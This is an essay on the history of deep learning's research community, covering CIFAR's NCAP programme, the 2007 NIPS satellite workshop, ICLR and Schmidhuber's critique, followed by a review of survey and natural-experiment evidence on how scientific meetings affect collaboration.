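The evidence on whether referees were wrong to be unenthusiastic is mixed. LeCun told Mitchell that the networks worked very well, and that people abandoned them only because the theory of other methods was easier. In a 2007 talk, he reported that an SVM got 43.3% of the test cases wrong on pairs of stereo images with cluttered backgrounds, while a convolutional network got 7.8% wrong. But that experiment had 291,600 training images, and LeCun's own laboratory distributed the data. In the interviews that Deep Dojo collected, he says that the convolutional networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s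 did much worse than conventional systems on the usual vision datasets of a few thousand images. Hinton adds that methods easier for a novice did as well or better on many problems. A student with a small dataset and limited time therefore had good reason to choose an SVM.

LeCun himself left the subject. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* says he was away from 1996 to 2002 and presents his absence as part of the "dark years". But he also gave Mitchell a more ordinary reason, which no workshop could have prevented. AT&T broke up in 1996, and the engineers who had turned his networks into cheque readers went to a different company. The patents on convolutional networks went to a third, NCR, where he says nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He spent about five years working on compressing scanned documents instead.

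NIPS had drifted from its founders' interests, and LeCun complained in a 2007 talk of an "acute convexivitis epidemic" there. He gave the talk, though, at an official NIPS workshop on efficient learning, whose organisers included Cortes, one of the inventors of SVMs. Hinton gave an official tutorial on deep networks at the same conference. NIPS's *Twenty-First Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2007) still advertised the event as the premier meeting on neural computation, with contributions from "a large number of intellectual communities". Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Sebastian Seung were among the most frequent NIPS authors in 2000. Dayan had been on the list of students for the 1990 summer school, and Frey and Seung later joined Hinton's programme.

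Even as NIPS drifted away from neural networks, it kept people with a background in them employed and respected, often while they worked on something else. It was much less help to anyone who insisted on publishing about neural networks. A conference devoted strictly to neural networks would have been friendlier to that work, but the joint IEEE and INNS conferences took that approach and lost their standing with the rest of machine learning.

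### A small programme with its own money

In 2004, about 15 people met Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programmes to approve, at a hotel in Vancouver to ask for money. A press report, *how artificial intelligence revolution* (2016), says he wrote the group's many disciplines on a whiteboard and noticed that everyone went quiet when Hinton spoke. The group described itself to him as "kind of weird". Silverman was a physician, and the report suggests that a computer scientist would probably have turned them down.

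CIFAR had supported Hinton before, starting in 1987. He led the new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP), for ten years. Bengio and David Fleet helped propose it, and the early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Richard Zemel, according to Sandusky. The proposal was about how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and how to build machines that learn in similar ways. LeCun, however, remembers the purpose as reviving machine-learning researchers' interest in neural networks.

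The members met in closed workshops. *Global Scholar Awards for New Investigators*, a notice written after the programme changed its name, describes CIFAR's programmes as holding small, workshop-style meetings for 30 to 40 members a few times a year. Judging by the 15 people in Vancouver, NCAP may have been smaller at first. Its meetings also included researchers with other views. Radford Neal, a leading Bayesian, gave a talk at a CIFAR workshop in 2004, and Hinton argued from the audience.

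CIFAR spent about $10 million over ten years, according to the press report. Shared among 30 to 40 people, that is $25,000 to $33,000 each per year, enough for travel, meetings and perhaps part of a student's salary, but far too little to run a laboratory. Universities and ordinary research grants must have paid for most of the science. CIFAR's money also paid for the summer school and for a session alongside NIPS in 2007. Swiss, German and European agencies were funding Jürgen Schmidhuber's work at the time, so the report is wrong to describe CIFAR as pretty much the only organisation backing neural networks.

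NCAP's members could also plan ahead. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, so they had four years before their first review and six before the next. Someone who expects to see the same 30 people several times a year for the rest of the decade can risk showing them unfinished work.

### Training one layer at a time

NCAP's best-known early result was a method for training networks with many layers, which Hinton published with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh in 2006. Backpropagation had trouble with such networks, partly because it multiplies the error signal at every layer by the slope of the unit's response. For units with the S-shaped response curve 1/(1 + e^(−a)), that slope is never more than ¼. If the weights are around 1, a path back through five layers shrinks the signal to at most (¼)⁵, or about a thousandth, and the lowest layers hardly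 learn.

Hinton's method trains the lowest layer first, without any error signal from above. It uses a simplified Boltzmann machine, called a restricted one, in which units connect only to units in the other layer. The hidden units then do not affect one another directly, so the machine can set them all in one step instead of waiting for the whole network to settle. The procedure goes like this:

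1. Show an image to the visible units, and switch on each hidden unit j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Σ_i w_ij v_i)), where v_i is the state of visible unit i.
2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the image by the same rule, then work out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Change each weight in proportion to how often its two units are on together with the real image, minus how often they are on together with the reconstruction.
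4. After many images, freeze these weights. Treat the activity of the hidden units as the data for the next layer, and repeat.
5. Add an output layer, and use backpropagation with labelled examples to adjust the whole network.

Only the last step needs labels. By then each layer already detects something useful, so backpropagation has only to make small corrections.

Two other NCAP members soon had versions of their own. Bengio's group in Montreal stacked autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. LeCun's group in New York used a related design to prepare the first layer of a convolutional network, and reported the results at NIPS in 2006. A table in LeCun's slides lists Hinton's result as "in press, 2005", so LeCun evidently saw it before publication. Members of Price's invisible college shared unpublished results in this way, although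 LeCun could also have found a draft on Hinton's website.

The usual test was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The most telling result came from outside the programme, at Microsoft, where Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) had trained an ordinary convolutional network without pretraining any layers. They argued that having as many training examples as possible mattered most, and made extra ones by distorting the images they had. Patrice Simard had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, and John Platt was best known for a fast way to train SVMs. The error rates below are from LeCun.

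| Method | Distorted copies in training? | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | No | 1.40% |
| Hinton's layer-by-layer method, then backpropagation | No | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network, random starting weights | No | 0.70% |
| The same, with first layer trained in advance | No | 0.60% |
| Convolutional network of Simard and colleagues | Yes | 0.40% |
| LeCun's network, random starting weights | Yes | 0.49% |
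| The same, with first layer trained in advance | Yes | 0.39% |

Hinton's method made 95 mistakes where the SVM made 140, and neither used information about which pixels were adjacent. This was a real advance and reflected badly on kernel methods. The gain for convolutional networks was only ten images in 10,000, and the best result beat the one from 2003 by one image.

The method mattered mostly because it persuaded people that deep networks could be trained. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio and Ng were all "obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data in this period, and that it turned out to be unnecessary. Units that output their input when it is positive, and zero otherwise, have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, so the signal no longer shrinks by a factor of four at each layer. With such units and a few other tricks, backpropagation could train the whole network at once.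 Language models later made training on unlabelled text standard, but they train all their layers together. The close ties that spread the method so quickly may also have kept the group's members on the same unnecessary approach, a cost of small groups that their alumni seldom mention.

### The "pirate workshop" of 2007

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio proposed a workshop on deep learning for NIPS in 2007. They used the new name partly because "neural network" still made people laugh. LeCun told Mitchell that NIPS rejected it, so they held a "pirate workshop" with money from CIFAR, and hundreds of people came.

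Sources from 2007 support most of this. *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, a blog post written before the event, called the deep learning workshop unofficial, and a commenter asked why the organisers had turned the proposal down. NIPS listed no deep learning workshop among the official ones on the Friday. The organisers therefore almost certainly refused it, but their reason is uncertain. The blog post said there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. The official programme included workshops on music and the brain, topology, and web search, so the selectors must at least have thought those more deserving.

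"Pirate" is an exaggeration, because NIPS advertised the session on its own website. The page, *Neuro-Thursday*, called it a "satellite meeting" and listed it for 6 December, from 2:00 to 5:30 p.m. Entry was free but required separate registration. There was also a free bus afterwards to Whistler, the ski resort where the official workshops began the next morning. CIFAR's money would have been useful even if NIPS had accepted the session as an official workshop, because NIPS's *CALL FOR WORKSHOP PROPOSALS* (2007) warned that the conference could not pay for speakers' travel.

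The refusal may even have helped attendance. At least a dozen official workshops ran at the same time on Friday, while the deep learning session had almost no competition on Thursday afternoon. If LeCun's "hundreds" is right, the unofficial session drew more people than an official successor three years later, which had just over 150.

LeCun considers the session the rebirth of the field. He says that from about then, enough people were interested for a paper sent to NIPS or to ICML, the other main machine-learning conference, to reach referees who knew something about the subject. One afternoon could plausibly have had a lasting effect this way, though referees who know a subject can also be lenient towards it. Some of the new interest would have come anyway, since the method had been in print for over a year.

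### From Snowbird to ICLR

An official workshop followed at ICML in Montreal in June 2009. Its organisers were LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Kai Yu of NEC Laboratories, and its topics included how deep networks related to kernel methods (ICML, 2009). In 2010 NIPS accepted a workshop called *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Though this was a meeting of enthusiasts, it was meant to discuss "whether and why hierarchical systems are beneficial".

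The organisers also invited a serious critic. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a report by someone who attended, describes a talk by Jitendra Malik, a leading researcher in computer vision, who then joined a panel with Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Ng. Malik wanted "hyper supervision", meaning training examples with very precise labels and plenty of extra information, which was nearly the opposite of what the others were working on. NeurIPS's *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, the proposal for the 2011 workshop, listed "Critiques of deep learning" as a panel topic. The organisers also asked for a Friday so that there could be a dinner. A group becoming one of Crane's closed schools would hardly have invited such criticism. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook came to the deep learning workshop in 2013, six years after NIPS had refused to hold one.

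Computer vision conferences were slower to change. In late 2011 LeCun's group sent the main one, CVPR, a paper on using a neural network to label every pixel of an image. He says the network matched the best results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival, but all three reviews were very negative. One referee asked why anyone would have a network learn features that a person could design by hand. LeCun wrote to the programme chair that he would tell his students not to bother with the conference. ICML accepted the paper instead.

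LeCun and Bengio started their own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in 2013. According to ICLR's call for its 2016 meeting, researchers interested in how machines should represent data had no venue of their own. They did have workshops by 2013, but no conference with its own referees. ICLR also took over from the Snowbird workshop. To "carry on the tradition of the former Snowbird Learning Workshop", the 2016 call set aside a track for two- or three-page abstracts on very recent work. Referees would review these only lightly, and authors could publish the work elsewhere.

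Snowbird was invitation-only, but anyone could submit to ICLR. The organisers seem to have kept the part of the old workshop that can survive growth, a place to show unfinished work, and given up the restricted attendance. ICLR contributed little to the revival of neural networks, because they had already won the decisive contests before it first met.

### Schmidhuber's case against the circle

In their 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that "a group of researchers brought together by" CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006. Schmidhuber (2015) responded with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, whose title uses the three men's own joking name for themselves. He accused them of citing one another heavily and leaving out the people who had done the work first.

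Schmidhuber's examples include Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine, who trained networks with many layers from 1965 and described one with eight layers in 1971. Seppo Linnainmaa published the efficient form of backpropagation in 1970, and Dana Ballard stacked autoencoders in 1987. Schmidhuber himself trained a stack of networks one level at a time in the early 1990s. Each network learned to predict its input and passed a compressed version to the next. His group then moved on to ordinary supervised training, years before NCAP made the same change.

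The charge about citation is hard to judge by counting. In a field with few active groups, those groups are bound to cite one another, and a fair test would compare the citations with how relevant the neglected work was. LeCun's 2007 slides credit Fukushima, Tomaso Poggio and several others outside the circle for the layered design of vision systems, so he wasn't citing only his friends. The *Nature* article also spoke of reviving interest, which is different from inventing the methods, and Ivakhnenko's networks had not persuaded many machine-learning researchers by 2006. But Schmidhuber has a point that the sentence about CIFAR cites only work from its authors' own laboratories. Any history that relies on their interviews, as most do, will tend to have the same bias. (Schmidhuber is no neutral judge either, since several of the neglected papers are his.)

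The results from Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, are stronger evidence against the view that the meetings were necessary, because the group achieved them without NCAP's money or meetings. In 2010 it set a new record on MNIST with a plain deep network, trained by backpropagation on distorted images using graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that draw video-game images. In 2011 it won a contest in recognising traffic signs at that year's joint conference on neural networks, the series that NIPS had overtaken. Its error rate was half that of human testers and a third that of the best competing program, which LeCun had co-authored. In 2012 the group won contests in medical imaging. It did all this without training layers in advance.

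Lugano had some contact with other neural-network researchers, since Schmidhuber was on the list of students for the 1990 summer school. But his group had no equivalent of NCAP, as far as anyone has described, and relied on grants from Swiss, German and European agencies. Deep networks would therefore probably have won contests at about the same time if CIFAR had turned Hinton down. NCAP probably changed how many people were ready to use them and who got the credit.

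### Faster computers and more data

Hinton told Mitchell that the main problem after 1986 was a lack of data and computing power, and that he and his colleagues hadn't realised it. LeCun agrees. He and others had devised several ingenious additions that let networks perform almost as well as conventional vision systems on small datasets, but he told Deep Dojo that large datasets, large networks and fast computers made all these additions "moot".

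Hinton heard about GPUs around 2006 from a former student, Richard Szeliski. They made his programs run about 30 times faster, and in 2009 he told an audience of about a thousand at NIPS to buy them from Nvidia. A conference is a very good way to spread such advice, but the chips existed because of demand from video game players.

Speech recognition was the first field to switch to neural networks because it already had the training data. DARPA had wanted a way to compare speech systems, and its programme had left researchers with millions of examples. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took neural networks to Microsoft, and within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade, as Haigh relates in Communications of the ACM. IBM and Google soon switched as well.

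The data for vision came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li had put together. It had a yearly contest, and LeCun saw that a convolutional network could win it, but Hinton says none of the students and postdocs in LeCun's laboratory would take on the work. In Toronto, Ilya Sutskever had the same idea, and Alex Krizhevsky wrote the program and ran it on two GPUs in his bedroom. The best conventional systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25%, where an error meant that the correct label was not among the program's top five guesses. In 2012 Krizhevsky's network had an error rate of 15% or 16%.

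NCAP deserves some of the credit for this, since Sutskever had spoken at its summer school in 2007 and Hinton's laboratory was at the centre of the programme. But the result convinced people who had not been persuaded by eight years of meetings. Malik, who had argued with the group at NIPS in 2010, accepted that they had been right. So did Andrew Zisserman, another prominent critic in computer vision, who put some very good students and postdocs on the problem. By Hinton's account, they were building better networks than Toronto's in about a year.

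## What surveys and natural experiments show about the effect of community

In February 1990, Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT's management school mailed a questionnaire to 2,037 neural-network researchers in 35 countries, asking why they had joined the field and what might make them leave. Those who had joined before the field was respectable cared less than newcomers about what other researchers thought or did. This weakens the case that meetings kept connectionism alive, because these early researchers were the people the meetings were supposed to have kept in the field.

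The survey can't settle the question, mainly because Rappa and Debackere could reach only people who were still in the field. Better evidence comes from other sciences, where a hurricane, a war or a random draw determined which researchers met. These studies show that meetings cause collaboration, but they measure papers, grant applications and citations rather than whether a field survives.

### The 1990 survey

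For *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) collected the names of more than 3,000 neural-network researchers from books, articles and conference proceedings published in 1988 and 1989. They had exact addresses for about two-thirds of them. After a reminder by post and notices on electronic bulletin boards, 720 people returned a completed questionnaire, or 38.4% of those who presumably received one. The respondents matched the mailing list in geography, type of institution and discipline. They may still have been more enthusiastic than average, since someone losing interest in neural networks is unlikely to complete a twelve-page questionnaire about them.

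Rappa and Debackere define early entrants as people who start and continue working in a field before their peers widely accept it as significant or legitimate. (Their *Bootleggers and bandwagoners* (1991) calls early entrants bootleggers and late entrants bandwagoners.) They chose a cut-off date from the field's history, which put the earliest quarter of the respondents in this group. They estimate that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked on neural networks in the early 1970s. But a quarter of 3,000 is 750, so if the respondents were typical, many of the early entrants must have arrived in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The early entrants are a much broader group than the dozen people Olazaran names, and some probably joined when the PDP group was already meeting.

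Respondents rated ten possible reasons for joining, from 1 (not at all important) to 7 (very important). Early entrants gave more weight than late entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks. They gave less weight to the opinions of leading researchers, other people's successes, recognition by peers, the availability of funding and a lack of other topics to pursue. They also cared less about how many people were in the field and how fast it was growing.

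Respondents then rated twelve things that might reduce their interest, such as slow technical progress, a loss of funding or overcrowding. Early and late entrants gave significantly different answers on ten of the twelve. The exceptions were a decline in the intellectual challenge and a rise in the cost of research. Finally, respondents said how long they would stay in the field if it kept progressing at its current rate. The figures below are for academics only.

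| | Early entrants | Late entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of academics | 95 | 282 |
| Were students when they joined | Nearly 70% | About 54% |
| Average age on joining, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average age on joining, graduates | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Planned to continue for | More than ten years | Two to five years |

The difference in plans is large, and it remained when the authors compared people of similar age or experience. *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field* (Rappa and Debackere, 1995) likewise found that early entrants were significantly less influenced by the field's social life, after allowing for age group and experience.

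Debackere and Rappa (1994), in *Institutional Variations in Problem Choice and Persistence Among Scientists*, found that early and late entrants differed in this way mainly in academia, and did not differ in companies. This makes sense if employers decide what their scientists work on. LeCun, for example, stopped working on neural networks after AT&T broke up in 1996, despite his enthusiasm for them.

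The papers of 1991, 1994 and 1995 agree, but they all draw on the same survey, so they amount to one piece of evidence. *An international comparison of scientists in an emerging field* (Debackere and Rappa, 1993) compares nearly 600 neural-network scientists in France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the USA, and probably draws on the same questionnaires.

### Would the early entrants have stayed anyway?

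The survey is weak evidence that meetings make no difference to whether a field survives, because it would probably have looked much the same if they had mattered a great deal. Some committed people may stay in a field whatever happens. Grossberg, for example, kept going for years with very little encouragement.

In an invented example, 100 people join the field in 1975, and half of them need the company of like-minded colleagues. Company is scarce, so by 1990 only 10 of the 50 who need it remain, along with 30 of the 50 who don't. Another 100 people with the same mixture join in 1988, and nearly all are still there in 1990. A survey that year would find that 75% of the remaining early entrants could do without company, against 50% of the late ones. The difference would arise because people who needed company had left, but it would look as if a special kind of person had joined early. If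 the early entrants who needed company had stayed at the same rate as the others, the field would have had 20 more members in 1990.

Rappa and Debackere recognized a milder version of this problem, warning that older early entrants were more likely to have retired. They also warned that people may misremember why they made a decision years ago. Dropping out is a more serious problem, and their definition of an early entrant makes it worse because it includes only those who continued in the field. Someone who has worked on neural networks for ten years will naturally expect to go on longer than someone who started last year. Some of the newcomers of 1988 would also prove very persistent, but nobody could identify them in 1990.

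A further problem with the questions about joining is that there was little generous funding in 1975 and few successes by others, so early entrants were almost bound to give those reasons less weight, whatever their personalities. The questions about leaving are fairer, because everyone answered them about the same conditions in 1990. However, none of the 22 reasons for joining or leaving mentions conferences, workshops or summer schools. A researcher may not care what leading figures think and still depend on a yearly meeting with five people who understand the work.

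More surprisingly, early and late entrants reported about the same amount of encouragement from their supervisors and colleagues. Perhaps most early entrants were less isolated than Hinton, who argued constantly with his supervisor. Or perhaps those with no encouragement had given up, in which case some personal support was almost necessary to last until 1990. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the second would mean that a few sympathetic people nearby can matter even to someone indifferent to the wider profession's opinions.

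Researchers who entered the field early, as students, were also more likely than students who entered late to have been at top-ranked universities. Rappa and Debackere suggest that these universities may have more resources for students who want to take risks. This is another reason not to attribute persistence to temperament alone.

Meetings can also make a field more productive without affecting who stays. Anderson and Kohonen would probably both have gone on working if they had never met, but each had results that the other could have used. Staying in a field is only useful if the subject turns out to be worth it, and the connectionists' stubbornness looks admirable partly because their approach succeeded. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) follows the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active in leading machine-learning venues in the ten years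 before 2012. It argues that persistence can become a liability when a field changes direction, as machine learning did after Krizhevsky's network won the ImageNet contest.

In later work on organisations rather than individuals, Rappa, Debackere and Bart Clarysse proposed that a laboratory or company is more likely to continue with a new technology if it belongs to a closely connected group of collaborators, and that it continues for longer the more partners it has. *Survival in the network* (Debackere, Clarysse and Rappa, 1993) argues that partners supply practical knowledge that nobody writes down. But if the partners all work with one another, they may come to know much the same things. If five laboratories already have nine of the ten possible links among them, a sixth that joins gets a common agenda but probably few new ideas.

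The idea fits the history of NCAP, whose members spread a useful method quickly and then kept working on unlabelled data together for longer than they needed to. But it is hard to test. An organisation that stays in a field for ten years has more time to collect partners than one that leaves after two, so the survivors would tend to be better connected even if connections did not help them survive. To find out whether connections do help, researchers would need a case where something unrelated to an organisation's prospects changed its connections.

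### A meeting that a hurricane cancelled

In late August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting at less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was about to make landfall. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses the cancellation as a natural experiment.

People who attend a conference differ from those who stay at home. They may be more ambitious, have larger travel budgets or already be planning a paper together, so they might have gone on to collaborate more even without the conference. The stories of famous summer-school students have the same weakness, since the schools picked promising people. The hurricane, however, prevented political scientists from meeting in 2012 regardless of their talent or plans, and those due to attend that year were otherwise much like those who attended in other years.

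Campos and colleagues assembled data on 17,467 academics and compared how their collaborations changed over time:

effect of cancellation = (change for people due at the cancelled meeting) − (change for people at meetings that took place)

A difference-in-differences comparison can estimate the effect of cancelling the 2012 meeting. Suppose that 6% of people at an ordinary meeting had written with another participant beforehand and 10% do so afterwards, a rise of four percentage points. Suppose the 2012 group started at 7%. With a meeting, it should have reached 11%. If it reached only 9.2%, the cancellation lowered the share by 1.8 points, or about 16% of the expected figure. Subtracting the earlier level stops a group that was always more sociable from distorting the result. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the meeting had gone ahead.

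Those percentages are invented, but the cancellation did reduce a person's chance of writing an article with another participant by an estimated 16%. The Iceberg's *Lost in the Storm*, a summary for the conference trade, puts the benefit of attending at "close to 18%". The two figures nearly agree, because reversing a 16% fall takes a 19% rise. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* gives a count of papers instead. The people due to attend were expected to produce 624 joint papers but produced 548, a shortfall of 76, or 12%.

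Most of the collaboration therefore happened without the meeting. The losses fell disproportionately on people who worked far apart on closely related subjects, as Anderson in New York and Kohonen in Helsinki did in 1972. Campos and colleagues also found that conferences seem to make the co-authorship network less clustered, meaning that a person's co-authors are less likely to have written with one another. Conferences therefore seem to link groups that would otherwise stay apart. Teams that formed among people at the same conference published more successfully afterward, especially if they were new or worked in different places. The evidence for that last result is weaker, because the hurricane did not determine which people at the other conferences chose to work together.

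An estimate from political science may be too low for a small, scattered field. Political scientists who missed one meeting still had an established profession and other conferences that year, while the researchers who came to La Jolla in 1979 had no obvious alternative. The estimate could also be too high, because a very large political science meeting offers many more possible co-authors than a field of a dozen people. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

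The cancellation also affected how many people noticed a paper. *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Lopez de Leon and McQuillin used more than 15,000 papers from the same association's meetings and from the 2012 meeting of political scientists in the American Midwest. They estimated that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited over the next four years by about five percentage points. Researchers had already written and submitted the papers for the cancelled talks, so the difference cannot simply be because better papers were presented.

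### Small meetings and random introductions

The PDP meetings and the early NCAP workshops were much smaller than a national congress. The closest comparison is the Gordon Research Conferences, a prestigious series of specialised meetings in the natural sciences. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, studied more than 1,200 attendees at 15 of these conferences, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*. Attendees with no earlier collaborators at the conference became more likely to collaborate with another attendee, and those with earlier collaborators there were more likely to continue working with them.

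Chai and Freeman, who had no hurricane to use as a natural experiment, compared changes over time, as Campos and colleagues did. They also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a person attends but does not otherwise affect whom they work with. A flight cancellation would be a good example. If people whose flights left on time later collaborated more than people whose flights were cancelled, the meeting would be the natural explanation. The method depends on the assumption that the variable has no other influence, which is usually harder to defend than the assumption that a hurricane strikes at random.

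Junior researchers gained more from the Gordon conferences, as did people who worked close to the venue and people with established ties to the conference. A small meeting may therefore greatly help newcomers who already have a connection, such as a graduate student whose supervisor attends regularly, and do little for someone like Werbos, who had relevant work but no connection to the group.

*Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2013) contradicts this optimistic picture. It compares researchers who attended invitation-only seminars with those who were absent. The two groups were equally productive. Attendees wrote together more than absentees did, but their collaboration showed no lasting increase after the seminar, and it declined gradually in both groups. A simple count of attendees' joint papers would have made the seminars look effective, because people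 who already worked together were more likely to attend.

The result is even more discouraging for seminars meant to launch a new area. The people invited had collaborated relatively little beforehand, which left plenty of room for growth, but their collaboration showed no unusual increase. Academic newcomers showed no special benefit either. The La Jolla workshop of 1979 had much the same purpose as these seminars.

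However, a modest effect would be hard to see in a small group. If ten of the 780 possible pairs in a 40-person seminar would have collaborated anyway, raising that number by a sixth adds fewer than two pairs. Pooling many seminars helps, but the number of joint papers also changes for other reasons. Averages can also miss what mattered most about La Jolla, where one introduction, between Hinton and Sejnowski, led to the Boltzmann machine. If one workshop in 20 produces a partnership like that and the rest produce nothing, the average will be low, but the series may still have been worth holding.

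Random assignment gives the clearest evidence. If experimenters draw lots to decide who meets, the two groups will be alike on average in talent, ambition and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. Any later difference too large to be chance must come from the meeting.

In *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (2012), Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues brought together, face to face, a random selection of biomedical researchers from Harvard Medical School's hospitals and research centres who were interested in applying for a grant. Two researchers who had been in the same place were almost 70% more likely to apply together. That increase is from a very low starting point, since any two people picked from a big medical school are unlikely to apply for a grant together.

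*Engineering serendipity* follows what appears to be the same event, a symposium on medical imaging in early 2012, over a longer period. The experimenters assigned scientists to rooms at random, gave them electronic badges that recorded who interacted with whom, and tracked their publications for six years. Pairs who interacted wrote more papers together if their interests partly overlapped. But pairs from the same field cited each other less after meeting, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. So introducing people who do nearly the same work, as the organisers of La Jolla wanted to do, can have mixed results. Connectionists in 1979 may have been too few to worry much about competition, but they probably worried more later, when they disputed who had invented what.

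Organisers can also increase the number of useful introductions by planning who talks to whom. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) examines four conferences that assigned participants to small discussion groups. People who interacted more were more likely to form teams. This could be because the organisers had grouped people with similar interests, so for one conference the researchers generated other schedules that the organisers could equally well have used. If the groups had no effect, the eventual teammates should have had about as much contact under these alternatives as under the real schedule. Instead, the researchers could identify the real group assignments among the alternatives using only a list of who later collaborated. This is strong evidence that the groups helped to produce the teams, though it comes from one conference and does not show whether the teams did good work.

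A schedule of this kind might have helped the later CIFAR summer schools, which had nearly 200 students. The early connectionist meetings did not need one, because a dozen people in a room will all talk to one another.

### Repeated contact, and contact that stops

Feldman thought that the four or so small meetings after La Jolla mattered more than the workshop itself. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, a study of American grant reviewers, offers some support for the value of meeting repeatedly. The National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the country's medical research, convene panels of scientists to judge applications. The study compares pairs of scientists whose time on a panel overlapped with pairs who just missed each other.

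Scientists who had served together cited each other more. The effect lasted for up to ten years and grew with the number of times they had met. If meeting only made people aware of each other, the first meeting should have produced nearly all of the effect. The study therefore suggests that familiarity matters too, perhaps because people trust or understand the work of someone they know. Some of the extra citations could also be politeness to a colleague, which would not help science.

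Head and colleagues found that mathematicians who attended the same Joint Mathematics Meeting between 1990 and 2009 were also more likely to cite one another, especially if one had attended the session where the other presented the cited paper. But people choose sessions on subjects they already care about, so this is weaker evidence than the timing of panel service.

The First World War was a much bigger test. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries had little contact with those in Germany and its allies, and the Allies kept scientists from the defeated countries out of international conferences for years after the war. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that citations between the two camps fell. They also found that scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad went on to publish less in the top journals than those who had relied on leading research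 at home.

Graduate students did not choose to be cut off from Berlin or Paris in 1914, so the study is better evidence than a comparison of sociable and unsociable scientists. But the war disrupted much more than conferences. Journals arrived late or not at all, letters could not cross the front, and hostility gave people reasons not to cite the other side even when they had read its work. The study therefore shows that losing contact as a whole does damage, but not how much of the damage came from missing the meetings or how much a good supply of journals would have repaired. In the 1970s connectionists could send letters and read journals, yet Anderson and Kohonen still overlooked each other's predecessors.

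### Can online contact replace meetings?

Researchers who are short of travel money can now meet by video, an option the connectionists of 1979 did not have. If video works as well as meeting in person, keeping a scattered field together would cost much less. The evidence on video meetings is less direct than the evidence on conferences.

*The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) compares scientific papers from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Collaborations spread over a wider area, but their citation impact fell. The paper's explanation is that digital tools can expand networks but can't fully replace the creativity and chance encounters of meeting in person.

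The explanation may be right, but the data don't establish it. Citations are a poor measure of chance encounters, and the pandemic also closed laboratories and schools and moved many researchers to new subjects. The wider reach of online work could itself have lowered the average. If researchers at little-known universities were able to join projects for the first time, and their papers drew fewer citations because of reputation, the average would have fallen even though nobody's work had got worse. Researchers in a minority field might gladly accept a lower average in exchange for wider reach, since their first difficulty is finding colleagues.

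Some organisers are more enthusiastic about online meetings. *A Practical Guide to Hosting a Virtual Conference* (2025), by the organisers of an online astrophysics meeting called Halo21, describes virtual meetings as very fruitful and suggests that they may energise a scientific community even more than traditional ones. The organisers saw the meeting first-hand, but people who write a guide to their own event are likely to be pleased with how it went. Their opinion is evidence that an online meeting can go well, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the same people had met in person.

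A better test would copy the Harvard experiment. Organisers could assign some pairs to talk in person and others to talk by video for the same length of time, leave a third set unintroduced, and count joint papers several years later. Until someone does this with enough researchers, it seems reasonable to expect online meetings to work well for discovering other people's work, and to be less confident that they build the familiarity that made NIH reviewers cite one another for ten years. A community can also combine the two, as the connectionists did by using a mailing list all year and meeting at NIPS and Snowbird.

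### Which functions have causal support

| What a venue can do | Causal evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce people who do related work | Good: the hurricane, Gordon conferences and random introductions | The effect is modest on average, and the invited seminars showed no lasting gain |
| Pass on methods and ideas | Fair: the hurricane, grant panels and the break after 1914 | Citations record ideas and miss practical skill |
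| Recruit students | Little | Nobody has compared applicants just above and just below a school's cut-off |
| Judge quality | Little | Better citations for presented papers may reflect publicity |
| Keep up morale | Little | Surveys reach those who stayed |

The ratings depend on what is easy to count, so a function without causal evidence may be as valuable as one with it. For example, a study of co-authorship would have missed Widrow's return to neural networks after Snowbird and the job at Carnegie Mellon that Fahlman helped Hinton get.

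It is harder to tell whether meetings can keep a whole field alive, because the experiments randomise pairs of people and a field is a single case. The right experiment would give a yearly workshop to some of many struggling fields and see which fields survived 20 years later. *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes a small version at the University of Florida. The researchers mapped who had published or won grants together, matched research communities in pairs with similar productivity and structure, and randomly chose one community in each pair to receive a new collaboration. In that community, they picked two investigators who had not worked together for three years and whose partnership would bring everyone else closest together, and offered them money to start a project.

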